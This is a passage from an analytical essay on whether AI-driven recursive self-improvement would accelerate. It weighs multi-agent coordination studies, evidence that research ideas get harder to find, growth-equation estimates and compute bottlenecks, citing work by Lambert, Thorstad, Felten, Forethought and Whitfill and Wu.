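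A manager could avoid this fall in output by stopping hiring at 97 or by dividing the workers into separate teams. Ten teams of 97 working on independent problems would together do about 144 times as much as one person. The steep fall in the last column therefore applies only to workers who must all stay consistent with one another. How far it applies to AI research depends on how well the research divides into modules.

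### Lambert's three losses

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert applies this reasoning to AI companies in his 2026 essay *Lossy self-improvement*. He imagines 10,000 remote workers in a data centre and thinks it will be nearly impossible to direct them all at one problem. Lambert accepts that AI is useful and expects at least a year of rapid progress, but thinks the trend will look more linear than exponential in hindsight.

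One reason is that the research AI can automate is too narrow. Agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's error on test data, but a model with a lower error isn't necessarily more useful to people. The best researchers keep track of many measures at once and get many ideas to work together. In post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into a finished product, Lambert says over 90 percent of the challenge is in the last 1 to 3 percent of performance, especially when the model mustn't get worse at anything else. He also remembers the excitement during his doctoral studies about AutoML, a field that tried to automate model design, but says it never changed his job.

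Lambert also expects diminishing returns from running more agents in parallel. Copies of similar models tend to propose similar solutions, and people have to supervise them. A researcher gains a lot from three or four agents, but few people can make good use of 30 or 40, and hardly anyone could think of 300 or 400 useful tasks a day. He predicts that models will soon have the same trouble finding enough work for other models.

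Finally, Lambert thinks people will always decide who gets computing power and money, though he considers this friction minor. He raises it mainly to counter the fear that AI systems could use billions of dollars' worth of computing power without involving anyone else.

The narrowness of automated research seems the most likely of these losses to fade, because it is a weakness of current models. Lambert argues that research is too wide a search with too vague a target, but human researchers make progress on the same search. AutoML is also a weak precedent, since its programs mostly searched among options that people had defined and couldn't read a paper or think of a new kind of experiment. The shortage of good tasks should also ease if models get better at judging what is worth trying.

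Companies choose how much control humans keep over resources, so better models wouldn't remove that control by themselves. It could even cause more delay as research speeds up. A weekly meeting to allocate computing power barely slows a project that takes months, but it would greatly slow one that takes hours.

Similarity is harder to judge. A better model's copies are still copies, and they may still miss the same things.

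### How much another copy adds

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measured how much independent evidence a team of AI agents provides. They use a standard formula from survey statistics, in which *N* agents are worth

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. Here *ρ* measures how closely the agents' answers agree, from 0 for independent answers to 1 for identical ones. This is Amdahl's law again, with agreement in place of the work that only one worker can do. If *ρ* stays at 0.05, even an unlimited number of agents is worth no more than 20 independent ones.

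In the experiments, *ρ* was often far higher. On difficult multiple-choice questions, 30 copies of a small open model that debated their answers were equivalent to about 1.2 independent agents, and they had agreed almost completely even before the debate. On mathematical word problems, where a wrong answer can be any number, 30 copies that reconsidered their own answers were equivalent to about six independent agents, but copies that saw one another's answers were equivalent to only 1.8. Seeing one another's answers made the copies more alike but not much more accurate than reconsidering alone would have. On these problems, agents did about as well when the experimenters showed them irrelevant text instead of other agents' answers.

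Agreement among the copies isn't a problem when they are all right. But they also tended to be wrong together, so voting couldn't remove many of their errors. Only mixing different families of models raised the limit on the group's accuracy.

These models were mostly small and all answered the same question. A company can give each research agent a different task, in which case having the same skills is no disadvantage. The result is more worrying for a company that hopes a thousand agents will find an idea that one agent missed, because they may all miss the same ideas.

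### One agent or a team on the same budget

A team of agents usually uses more computing power than a single agent, so it may do better only because it has done more thinking. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) removed this advantage by giving single agents and teams the same total number of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. They tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

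The teams were organized in four ways. In one, the agents worked alone and the system joined their results without checking them. In the others, the agents debated as equals, reported to a coordinator, or had a coordinator and also talked among themselves. The table shows the percentage change in success rate from the single agent to each team, so +81 percent means that successes rose from 35 in 100 to 63.

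| Task | Single agent's success rate | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% (coordinator) | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | +9% (debate) | −35% (alone) |
| Office work with 16 tools | 63% | +6% (debate) | −11% |
| Command-line computer tasks | 34% | +2% (alone) | −19% (coordinator) |
| Fixing software | 52% | −2% (coordinator and talk) | −15% (alone) |
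| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −39% (coordinator and talk) | −70% (alone) |

Averaged over all tasks and structures, teams did 0.3 percent worse than single agents. Their performance depended most on whether the task could be divided. In the financial task, one agent could read regulatory news while another searched company filings and a third looked at operations. In Minecraft, a single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials into place and crafted the object. A team assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory, which every agent could already see, to another, so only the third agent did necessary work.

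Teams also used up their budget on coordination. A single agent took about 7 turns to finish a task, while teams took between 11 and 44, which left less of the budget for thinking in each turn. Kim and colleagues estimate from the trend in small teams that ten agents would need about 157 turns.

Teams gained almost nothing on the software and command-line tasks, which most resemble AI development. But each model attempted only 20 problems of each kind, too few to detect small differences.

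Kim and colleagues also estimate that adding agents starts to do harm once a single agent succeeds more than about 45 percent of the time, which would mean that better models make teams less useful. The rule fitted about 15 of 16 combinations of model and task in software and command-line work, but it did not fit the office tasks, where a single agent succeeded 63 percent of the time and debate still helped slightly. The statistical evidence for the threshold also weakens once the analysis accounts for having only six kinds of task. Even if the rule is right, a company that has just built a better model will move on to harder problems, where a single agent still fails.

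Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, compared a single agent with five kinds of team on questions that require several facts in sequence. With up to 1,000 tokens of thinking, the single agent answered 41.8 percent correctly on average, and the best kind of team 38.8 percent. With up to 10,000 tokens, the difference nearly disappeared, at 42.6 and 42.3 percent.

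Tran and Kiela explain the single agent's advantage with a theorem from information theory. A message can't contain more information about the answer than the material its sender wrote it from, so an agent that sees all the material and uses it perfectly can't do worse than one that sees only messages about it. Real models don't use it perfectly. When Tran and Kiela replaced 70 percent of the context with random tokens, a team that worked through the question in steps did better than the single agent. Teams may therefore be more useful in research than these results suggest, because a large project contains more material than one agent can use well.

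Comparisons at equal budget also don't measure how much more work gets done when the number of agents and the budget grow together, which is important for recursive self-improvement. A company that doubles its supply of chips can double both, instead of dividing its old budget among more agents.

### Splitting one job among several agents

In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) timed teams of one to five copies of the same model on programming jobs with 20 parts. When 18 parts were independent and the experimenters had assigned them in advance, teams typically worked about 2.2 times as fast as one agent. The maximum speedup for five agents under Amdahl's law is about 3.6 times. When 16 parts depended on one another, teams were only 1.13 times as fast as one agent on average, yet they used almost six times as many tokens.

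Results were worse when the agents had to divide the work themselves. Across all the jobs, the median team with assigned tasks was 1.36 times as fast as a single agent, but the median self-organised team was only 0.88 times as fast. Agents overwrote one another's files and started on parts before the parts they depended on existed. The median number of failed tests rose from 4 to 19. One advantage of self-organisation was that agents that finished early could take over work from slower ones.

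*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI agents cooperate on 652 programming tasks. Two agents each add a feature to their own copy of the same program, and software then merges their changes. The features are compatible but usually affect the same parts of the program. Pairs of agents based on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25 percent of the time, roughly half as often as one agent that added both features. In a smaller test of 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6 percent with two agents to 46.5 percent with three and 30 percent with four.

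The agents could send each other messages, and some spent up to a fifth of their actions doing so. This reduced the number of conflicting edits but didn't noticeably raise the success rate. In one case, two agents agreed on which lines each would edit but never discussed what values their code should use. Their edits merged without conflicts, but the program didn't work.

Researchers have also looked for the best team size but haven't found one that holds generally. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that accuracy on abstract algebra rose from 60.8 percent with two agents to 72.6 percent with four, then fell to 64.7 percent with eight. These percentages match 31, 37 and 33 correct answers out of 51, so the fall may amount to only four questions. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) built web applications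 with up to 32 agents and found that token use per agent was lowest with about eight. But total token use kept rising as agents were added, and tokens per agent don't measure the quality or speed of the work, so this result doesn't show that eight is the best size or how 10,000 agents would perform.

### Whether AI systems would have human coordination costs

Yudkowsky thinks human teams are a poor guide to how AI systems would scale. In his reply to Chollet for MIRI, he notes that Kasparov beat thousands of online opponents who voted on each move, and suggests that they lost because speech carries so little information between human brains. AI systems could copy what they know and exchange it much faster.

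Kasparov's game against a crowd is good evidence that adding people doesn't necessarily make a group more capable. But voting on every move is a poor way to combine their abilities, because the majority can change its plan from one move to the next. Kasparov was also better than anyone in the crowd, and nobody could have assembled a whole team of players as good as him. An AI company, however, can run as many copies of its best model as its chips allow.

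Copying an AI agent removes one of the costs behind Brooks's law, since the new copy already has the others' skills and needs no general training. But it doesn't automatically know what the others have done since they started. In CooperBench, the paired agents were often copies of the same model, and their messages arrived immediately, yet they still misunderstood each other. Khatua and colleagues examined 50 failures by hand. In 42 percent of them, one agent had clearly announced what it was doing, but its partner carried on as if that work didn't exist. Faster messaging wouldn't have helped in these cases, because the information had already arrived.

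Part of this failure comes from the design of the experiment, which prevented the agents from seeing each other's code. A company could give its agents a shared, constantly updated record of the project. Kim and colleagues suggest that models might also exchange their internal states directly instead of writing messages, which could change how communication overhead grows with team size, but they didn't test this. Yudkowsky's reply is therefore plausible as a claim about what AI systems could do, but the experiments show that being copies of the same model isn't enough to make agents coordinate well.

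Training might also improve coordination. In CooperBench, the rate of conflicting edits was 29.4 percent when an agent began with a plan and 51.5 percent when it didn't, and developers could reward planning first in training. Better models alone may not be enough. When Tran and Kiela tested successive versions of Google's Gemini, both single agents and teams improved, but teams never gained a consistent lead over single agents.

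AI developers can sometimes avoid the problem by letting one agent think for longer instead of adding a second. The experiments at equal budget suggest this often works at least as well. But on Tran and Kiela's questions, most of the benefit of longer thinking came within the first 1,000 or 2,000 tokens. An agent that does ten times as much thinking also takes ten times as long, unless it runs faster.

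Suppose that AI systems communicate well enough to reduce *b* in the earlier example by a factor of 100. By Gunther's formula, the best team size rises from 97 to about 975, but the highest throughput rises only from 14 to 19 times that of one worker, because 5 percent of the work still has to be done by one worker at a time. Making every agent ten times as fast would help more, because it would also speed up the work that can't be shared. But faster agents would still have to wait for things outside their control, such as a training run that takes a month.

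## Ideas that become harder to find

Even a perfectly coordinated team of AI researchers could slow down, because it would tend to make the easiest discoveries first. Economists call this the fishing-out effect. Thorstad compares it to fishing in a deep pond, where people first catch the fish that live in shallow water and bite readily. The remaining fish are deeper and warier, so the wait between catches grows from minutes to hours, days or weeks.

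Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured the effect by comparing how fast technologies improved with how much research went into them. They define research productivity as the percentage growth of a technology divided by the number of researchers working on it. Their best-known example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip roughly every two years. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of researchers needed to keep up that pace rose more than eighteenfold, so research productivity fell by the same factor. They found a similar decline in every case they studied. The blog Nintil mentions a 2020 follow-up by Böing and Hünermund that applied their method outside the United States.

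Thorstad adds two examples. American regulators approved over forty new drugs per billion dollars of research spending in the 1950s but less than one per billion in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Rich countries spent over 60 percent more on agricultural research in 1991 than in 1971, yet crop yields grew 15 percent more slowly.

Ideas for improving chips have become harder to find in the sense that each researcher contributes less percentage growth, and a commentator in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* asks why percentage growth should be the benchmark. If the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, it rose about three millionfold. The average researcher in 2014 therefore contributed an eighteenth as much percentage growth as one in 1971, but over 150,000 times as many additional transistors. Both figures are correct, but neither shows whether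 progress would have sped up or slowed down if the chips had been doing the research, which is what matters for recursive self-improvement.

### Reasons to expect growing difficulty

Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* uses these findings to argue that AI would also run short of good ideas. He accepts that AI systems might cope better with the growing stock of knowledge each new researcher must master. But he thinks fishing-out comes from the problems rather than the researchers, so replacing people with machines wouldn't remove it. Even a small fall in research productivity would become very large over many rounds of self-improvement.

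This last step ignores the number of researchers, which also compounds. If a thousandfold improvement in software makes each AI researcher a quarter as productive but lets a company run a thousand times as many of them, research goes 250 times faster. Thorstad notes that many models of explosive growth already include falling research productivity. His evidence that ideas will become harder to find is strong, but it doesn't show that research productivity will fall faster than the research workforce grows.

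Fishing-out is one of his five reasons for doubting an intelligence explosion. He also argues that the burden of proof lies with those who predict one, and he expects bottlenecks of the kind Amdahl's law describes. His fourth reason is physical limits. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, chips overheat, and new factories cost billions of dollars. Finally, he argues that exponential growth in computing power has produced at best linear growth in performance, though this claim depends heavily on the unit used to measure performance.

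Thorstad is more persuasive when he criticises the philosopher David Chalmers, who proposed that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers used the example of Alan Turing, who he thought was only fairly slightly more intelligent than an average person, yet could design a computer when the average person could design nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the start of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than him but unable to design a computer. Intelligence is different from the ability to design AI, and a self-improvement loop could improve one much faster than the other.

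In 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves described a related obstacle, which they called the complexity brake. They were answering Kurzweil's prediction of a singularity by 2045. In their view, each advance in understanding a natural system reveals more detail to explain. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes their claim that understanding the structure of the brain "is getting harder as we learn more".

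According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, Allen thought that creating the software for human-level AI would require understanding the brain in scientific detail, duplicating it, or building something equivalent from scratch. The complexity brake mainly affects the first route. The developers of today's language models took a route closer to the third, training their models without a detailed theory of how brains work. The brake could still matter later if further improvement required developers to understand why their models behave as they do. But Allen's argument was mostly about when human-level AI would arrive, so it provides little evidence about returns afterwards.

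The anthropologist Joseph Tainter argued more broadly in his 1988 book *The Collapse of Complex Societies* that societies solve problems by adding specialists, officials and infrastructure, and usually start with the solutions that need the fewest resources. Later additions need more resources and achieve less, until the benefits of more complexity no longer justify the resources it takes. The society may then collapse into a simpler form when the next crisis arrives. Tainter later applied the idea to invention, reporting in 2010 with Deborah Strumsky and José Lobo that patents per inventor in the United States had fallen by over 20 percent since the 1970s, as teams grew larger.

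Tainter's friction differs from fishing-out because complexity has running costs. An extra layer of administration, for example, costs money every year, whereas fishing-out only delays the next idea. In the growth equations, running costs are subtracted from the gains and can produce a ceiling, while fishing-out divides the gains, which only slows growth. An AI company would face Tainter's problem if each generation of models left it with more software and infrastructure to maintain. However, his examples come from human societies over centuries, and he gives no rate that we could transfer to AI. He also accepted that a society can postpone the decline by finding a cheap new source of energy.

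### When growth accelerates

Charles Jones, one of the economists who measured the decline in research productivity, had earlier proposed an equation that separates fishing-out from losses due to duplicated work:

d*A*/d*t* = *c* × *L*^*λ* × *A*^(1−*β*)

Here *A* is the level of technology, *L* is the number of researchers and *c* is a constant. The exponent *λ* (lambda) describes how much extra researchers help. If *λ* is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. Duplication and poor coordination make *λ* smaller. The exponent *β* (beta) describes fishing-out. If *β* is 0, a constant number of researchers produces constant percentage growth. If *β* is 0.5, percentage growth from the same workforce halves each time *A* quadruples.

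As long as people do the research, steady percentage growth requires a growing workforce whenever *β* is above 0. The result changes when AI does the research:

1. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software, and suppose that a company has a fixed number of chips. Software that needs half as much computation for the same work lets the company run twice as many AI researchers.
2. The number of researchers is therefore proportional to the efficiency of the software, so *L* can be replaced by *A* (multiplied by a constant).
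3. The equation then contains *A*^*λ* × *A*^(1−*β*), which is *A*^(1+*λ*−*β*).
4. Percentage growth rises with capability only if this exponent is above 1, which requires *λ* to be larger than *β*.

The table compares two invented cases that both start with growth of 10 percent a month.

| | *λ* = 0.6, *β* = 0.4 | *λ* = 0.6, *β* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of extra researchers when software efficiency doubles | 1.52 times the progress | 1.52 times the progress |
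| Effect of harder ideas on percentage growth | 0.76 times | 0.54 times |
| Combined effect on percentage growth | 1.15 times | 0.81 times |
| First doubling | 6.5 months | 7.7 months |
| Each later doubling | 13% shorter than the last | 23% longer than the last |
| Time to become 1,000 times as efficient | 37 months | 19 years |
| Infinite in the equation | month 50 | never |

Step 2 holds for software that makes an existing AI researcher cheaper to run, but a change that makes training cheaper doesn't automatically let a company run more copies of the finished model. To include improvements in ability, Forethought counts software as doubled when the total cognitive work it performs rises as much as it would if its efficiency had doubled. That makes the equation consistent but much harder to apply, because nobody has a direct measure of cognitive work.

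Writers also use the letter *r* for two different numbers. Ord's *r* is the exponent, 1 + *λ* − *β*, while Eth and Davidson's *r* is the ratio *λ*/*β*. Both are above 1 when growth accelerates, so they are easy to confuse. In the table's first case, the exponent is 1.2 and the ratio is 1.5. When *λ* is 1, a ratio of 3 corresponds to an exponent of only 1.67. If capability initially grew 10 percent a month, it would become infinite after 5 months with an exponent of 3, and after 15 months with an exponent of 1.67.

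The ratio is the number of times a technology doubles for each doubling of the total research ever done on it, at least while research grows steadily. For Moore's law, transistor numbers doubled about 21 times in 43 years, while the research workforce doubled a little over four times. That gives a ratio of about 5, close to Forethought's figures of about 5 for graphics chips and about 7 for computer hardware in general, which may be somewhat too high.

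Moore's law, the most famous example of ideas becoming harder to find, is therefore well above the threshold for accelerating growth. It didn't accelerate, because the researchers were people, and their number did not rise in proportion to the number of transistors. For the economy as a whole, however, Forethought notes that income per person has grown more slowly than research effort, which implies a ratio below 1. Research productivity can fall in either case, so we need estimates for AI software in particular.

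### Estimates for AI software

Forethought relies mainly on work by the research group Epoch AI, which compared improvements in several kinds of software with growth in the number of researchers. Epoch's central estimates of the ratio vary widely.

| Field | Ratio *λ*/*β* |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming, a method for finding the best use of limited resources | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
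| Reinforcement learning, measured by the amount of data needed | 1.6 |
| Programs that solve logical puzzles of the "satisfiability" type | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

Eth and Davidson consider image recognition the most relevant of these to advanced AI. From 2012 to 2022, the computation needed to train an image-recognition system to a given standard halved about every nine months. Epoch's 5th-to-95th-percentile range for the ratio is 0.8 to 2.4. The true uncertainty is greater because the number of researchers may not reflect how much useful research they did.

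Outcomes differ greatly across that range. Suppose *λ* is 1 and the first doubling of software after full automation takes a month. With a ratio of 0.8, each doubling takes 19 percent longer than the one before. With a ratio of 1.4, each takes 18 percent less time, and capability in the equation becomes infinite after about five and a half months. With a ratio of 2.4, it becomes infinite after three months.

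The figure for algorithms in general is the least reliable. It is a median improvement of 28 percent a year divided by growth of roughly 7 percent a year in US programming jobs and computer science degrees. But most programmers don't design algorithms, and nearly half of the algorithm families in the underlying study hardly improved. The median is therefore close to the point where the improvement rate drops to almost nothing, so a slightly different sample could have produced a much lower ratio. Forethought itself recommends treating this estimate with particular caution.

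Eth and Davidson then adjust the estimates upwards. They think that gains beyond better training methods, such as better scaffolds and faster text generation, could raise the ratio by up to a factor of two. New abilities that efficiency measurements miss might raise it by another factor of two. These adjustments bring their best guess to roughly 1 to 4. Eth and Davidson lower this to about 0.5 to 2 if hardware stays fixed, because past researchers had more computing power for experiments every year and may owe some of their success to it.

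The adjustments affect the conclusion as much as the data do. Doubling 1.4 twice gives 5.6, which implies a powerful explosion, while halving it gives 0.7, which implies that progress fizzles out. Counting improvements that the original measurements left out is reasonable, but the size of each correction is a matter of judgement. The image-recognition study also measured the computing power needed to train a system, whereas the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the computing power each one needs to run.

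Errors in counting researchers could make the estimated ratio of 1.4 too low or too high. The true ratio is higher if newcomers to the field were less productive than earlier researchers, because useful research then grew more slowly than the headcount. It is lower if existing researchers became more productive for reasons unrelated to the software, because useful research then grew faster than the headcount.

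*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), a later Forethought paper by Davidson and Tom Houlden, assumes a starting ratio between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, only slightly above the threshold. This range is wider than Epoch's for image recognition. Naam's more recent estimate is that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, which would put AI research well below the threshold. Current estimates therefore don't establish whether AI research is above or below it.

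The ratio is also unlikely to stay constant. Forethought expects it to fall to zero as software approaches the best possible performance on a given set of chips. So whether an explosion happens depends on how much room for improvement remains when AI takes over the research. Eth and Davidson think plenty of room probably remains, partly because developers will probably train such systems with far more computation than a person's brain uses while they grow up. They also infer that an explosion is more likely if full automation comes soon, before people have made most of the easier discoveries.

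### Whether science progresses linearly

Bloom and colleagues found that constant percentage growth requires more and more researchers. Chollet makes the stronger claim that exponentially growing resources produce only linear progress in science. Patrick Collison, a technology entrepreneur, and Michael Nielsen, a physicist, collected relevant evidence for their 2018 *Atlantic* article, *Science Is Getting Less Bang for Its Buck*. They asked scientists at leading universities to compare pairs of Nobel Prize-winning discoveries in their own fields and choose the more important one. They then calculated how often the scientists chose discoveries from each decade.

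Physicists rated the discoveries of the 1910s to the 1930s highest and those of later decades somewhat lower. In chemistry and medicine, later discoveries were rated slightly higher than earlier ones. Collison and Nielsen concluded that the most important breakthroughs were arriving at a nearly constant rate, although the number of scientists and their spending had grown enormously.

This is fairly good evidence of diminishing returns. The Nobel committees choose only a few discoveries a year. If science had simply produced more discoveries of the same quality as it expanded, the best few should have become more impressive, because the committees had more to choose from. Judging by the ratings, they mostly haven't.

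The survey may favor older discoveries, which have had longer to prove their importance and which scientists learn about as students. The traditional prizes also have no category for computer science, so the survey may miss progress in younger fields where the easy discoveries aren't yet gone. And because the scientists only chose between pairs, their answers rank the discoveries but don't measure how much more important one is than another. If every discovery of the 1980s were more valuable than every discovery of the 1930s, the later ones would win every comparison, whether they were twice as valuable or a hundred times as valuable.

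Suppose nevertheless that Chollet is right, and that after every ten major discoveries a field needs twice as many researchers to keep up its pace. If society doubles the number of researchers each time, discoveries arrive steadily and progress looks linear. Now suppose AI systems do the research, and twice as many systems make discoveries twice as fast. If ten discoveries about software let a company run four times as many systems, the next ten take half as long. If they let it run only 50 percent more, the next ten take a third longer.

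The condition is the same as in Jones's equation, but with discoveries as the unit. Linear progress in science shows how quickly the need for researchers has grown. To predict an explosion or rule one out, we also need to know how many researchers each discovery would add. Human science offers little evidence about this because discoveries have never directly created new scientists.

### Chess ratings and the choice of unit

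The computer scientist Ed Felten made a similar argument about AI in a series of posts for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. Chess programs gained about 50 Elo points a year for over 30 years, while computing power and the efficiency of algorithms both grew exponentially. Felten concluded that exponential improvements in an AI system's inputs can yield only linear improvements in its performance.

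*Singularity Skepticism 3* (CITP, 2018) responds to some readers' objection that Elo points are the wrong unit. On the logarithmic Elo scale, a 100-point lead means odds of about 1.8 to 1, so a program that steadily gains 50 points a year improves its odds against any fixed opponent by a third every year. Over 30 years, its rating rises by 1,500 points and its odds by a factor of about 5,600.

Felten acknowledges that the two scales make identical predictions, and that we can turn any linear measure into an exponential one or the reverse. He prefers Elo because chess officials adopted it long before the debate about AI, and because the United States Chess Federation divides players into classes of equal width on that scale. These are sensible reasons to use Elo for tournaments, but a convenient scale for classifying people isn't necessarily a good measure of how much a machine can contribute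 to AI research. One reader commented that we really have only an ordering of players from worse to better. Felten replied that this was arguably true of chess, but that image recognition has a natural measure, the share of pictures a system gets wrong. Even there, cutting errors from 2 percent to 1 percent isn't obviously a smaller improvement than cutting them from 20 percent to 10.

Thorstad uses the same kind of evidence. He cites a survey by Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power had brought linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of underground oil reservoirs. He also points out that the best chips went from 3,500 transistors in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many, yet few people would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. He challenges his opponents to name a plausible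 measure of intelligence that has risen exponentially. The odds of winning at chess are one candidate, though he could reasonably reply that they don't measure intelligence.

Transistor counts are a poor measure of intelligence. But a linear rise in a rating is also weak evidence that returns are diminishing in the sense that matters for self-improvement, because we can make the line curve upwards by changing the scale.

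Some facts don't depend on the unit of measurement. One is the date on which a system first does a particular thing, such as beat the world champion or design a better training method without help. Another is whether there is a ceiling. CITP gives the example of perfect play in chess, which no program can exceed on any scale. A program that makes one imperfect move every two games plays half its games perfectly and draws those against a perfect opponent. It therefore collects at least a quarter of the points, so its rating is at most about 200 points below perfection. Felten cites research by Ken Regan that puts perfect play at around 3,600 points. The best programs at the time were already at 3,400 to 3,500.

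Growth that becomes infinite at a finite date does so in any reasonable unit. If capability passes every finite level by month 20, so does its logarithm. Changing the unit can turn a linear curve into an exponential one, but it can't remove the singularity from Jones's equation when *λ* is larger than *β*. The most useful unit for judging self-improvement is probably the amount of research a system can do, for example the number of human researchers it could replace. Chess ratings and transistor counts matter only if they help us estimate that amount.

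Felten's own model of self-improvement shows how much depends on this choice. He asks what would happen if designing machines were like playing chess, so that exponential growth in a machine's intelligence produced only linear growth in its skill as a designer. In his earlier CITP post, the speed of improvement is therefore proportional to the logarithm of intelligence. If *I* is intelligence and *T* is time, then

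d*I*/d*T* = *k* × log(*I*)

and intelligence grows roughly as *T* × log(*T*), which is barely faster than linear. Suppose intelligence starts at 10 and rises by 10 percent in the first month. By the time it reaches 10,000, a thousand times the starting level, it is rising only four times as fast in absolute terms. The whole climb takes about 240 years, compared with more than 800 years for linear growth.

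The equation assumes that a designer with a given skill adds a fixed number of units of intelligence each month, which makes growth almost linear. If the designer instead improves intelligence by a fixed percentage each month, the equation becomes d*I*/d*T* = *k* × *I* × log(*I*). Returns to intelligence still diminish, because the designer's skill is only the logarithm of its intelligence, as in Felten's model. But growth is now super-exponential and close to an explosion, with intelligence rising a thousandfold in 32 months from the same start.

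Felten finds it very plausible that machine design resembles chess, given his background in computational complexity theory, but he says we can't know for sure. The record of AI software gives some support to the percentage version. Forethought cites an estimate that the computation needed to train a language model to a given standard halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, with a range of 5 to 14 months. Researchers kept multiplying efficiency instead of adding the same amount each year. But the number of researchers and their computing power also grew quickly throughout that period, so the record doesn't show how fast efficiency would have risen if either had stayed fixed.

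## Scarce compute, experiments and data

A company that automated its research could expand its research workforce much faster than its supply of chips. Those chips provide the computing power (compute) to train finished models and run experiments, and they would also have to run the AI researchers. The usual objection to an intelligence explosion driven by software alone is that researchers need experiments to test their ideas, so a million extra researchers may achieve little if they are all waiting for the same chips.

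### How far labour can replace compute

The elasticity of substitution, *σ* (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace another. It is the percentage by which firms change the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 percent. If *σ* is 2 and wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of compute, a company will use about 2 percent more compute per worker. If *σ* is 0, the ratio stays the same whatever the prices, just as a taxi needs one driver however much drivers earn.

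The usual formula, the constant-elasticity production function, assumes that *σ* is the same for every mix of inputs:

*R* = [*w* × *K*^*ρ* + (1 − *w*) × *L*^*ρ*]^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*

Here *R* is research output, *K* is compute, *L* is labour and *w* is the weight on compute. Suppose both weights are one half, compute stays at 1, and labour starts at 1 and grows without limit. If *σ* is 0.5, *ρ* is −1 and the formula becomes *R* = 1/(0.5 + 0.5/*L*). As labour grows, 0.5/*L* approaches zero and *R* approaches 2. For any *σ* below 1, the ceiling on *R* is 2 to the power *σ*/(1 − *σ*).

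| Elasticity *σ* | Output with 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1 million times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | none |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | 250,500 | none |

An estimate of *σ* for American manufacturing, with physical capital in place of compute, is about 0.7. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) reports that economic estimates generally imply ceilings between about 2 and 100. The ceiling also depends on the weights. With *σ* at 0.83, it falls from 32 to 7.6 if compute has a weight of two thirds, and rises to 243 if the weight is one third.

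These ceilings limit the speed of research, but capability can keep rising after research reaches them. Suppose software efficiency now doubles every eight months, and unlimited AI labour immediately raises research output to a ceiling of 32 times its current rate. Suppose also that researchers never duplicate one another's work, and that percentage growth halves each time efficiency quadruples because ideas become harder to find. The first doubling then takes nine days and a thousandfold improvement takes about 22 months, by which time growth has slowed to roughly its original pace. If the ceiling is only twice the current rate, the same improvement takes about 29 years. A compute bottleneck can therefore prevent ever-accelerating growth and still allow a very large burst of progress.

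Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out when growth keeps accelerating on fixed compute. In the notation of Jones's equation, where *λ* describes how much extra researchers help and *β* how quickly ideas become harder to find, the condition depends on *σ*:

- If *σ* is above 1, *λ* must be larger than *β*, as in the case without a compute bottleneck.
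- If *σ* is exactly 1, *λ* multiplied by labour's weight must be larger than *β*.
- If *σ* is below 1, *β* must be negative, so that ideas become easier to find.

Whitfill and Wu find the last condition fairly implausible because, if it held, a constant number of human researchers could produce an explosion without help from AI.

### Opposite answers from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu also made a first attempt to estimate *σ* for AI research. They collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, covering headcount, wages, the price of renting chips and the compute used for training. They assumed companies choose the cheapest mix of compute and labour for the research they want to do. If the two are good substitutes, companies should use far more compute per employee as compute becomes cheaper relative to wages.

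The data seem to show that companies can readily substitute compute and labour for each other. The estimated elasticity of substitution between the two, *σ*, is 2.58, which means that when wages double relative to the price of compute, companies use about six times as much compute per employee. If so, abundant AI labour could make up for scarce chips.

But the models that companies want to improve have also grown. An experiment large enough to be informative in 2016 may reveal little about a model trained with thousands of times as much compute. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version, in which the scarce input is the number of experiments close to the size of the largest models. In this version, the estimate is −0.10. Negative values are impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra labour would achieve nothing without extra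 experiments.

Both answers come from the fall in wages' share of research spending. Raw compute became cheaper relative to labour, so its rising share of spending suggests that companies were replacing labour with it. Near-frontier experiments became more expensive relative to labour, so their rising share suggests that companies couldn't replace them with labour.

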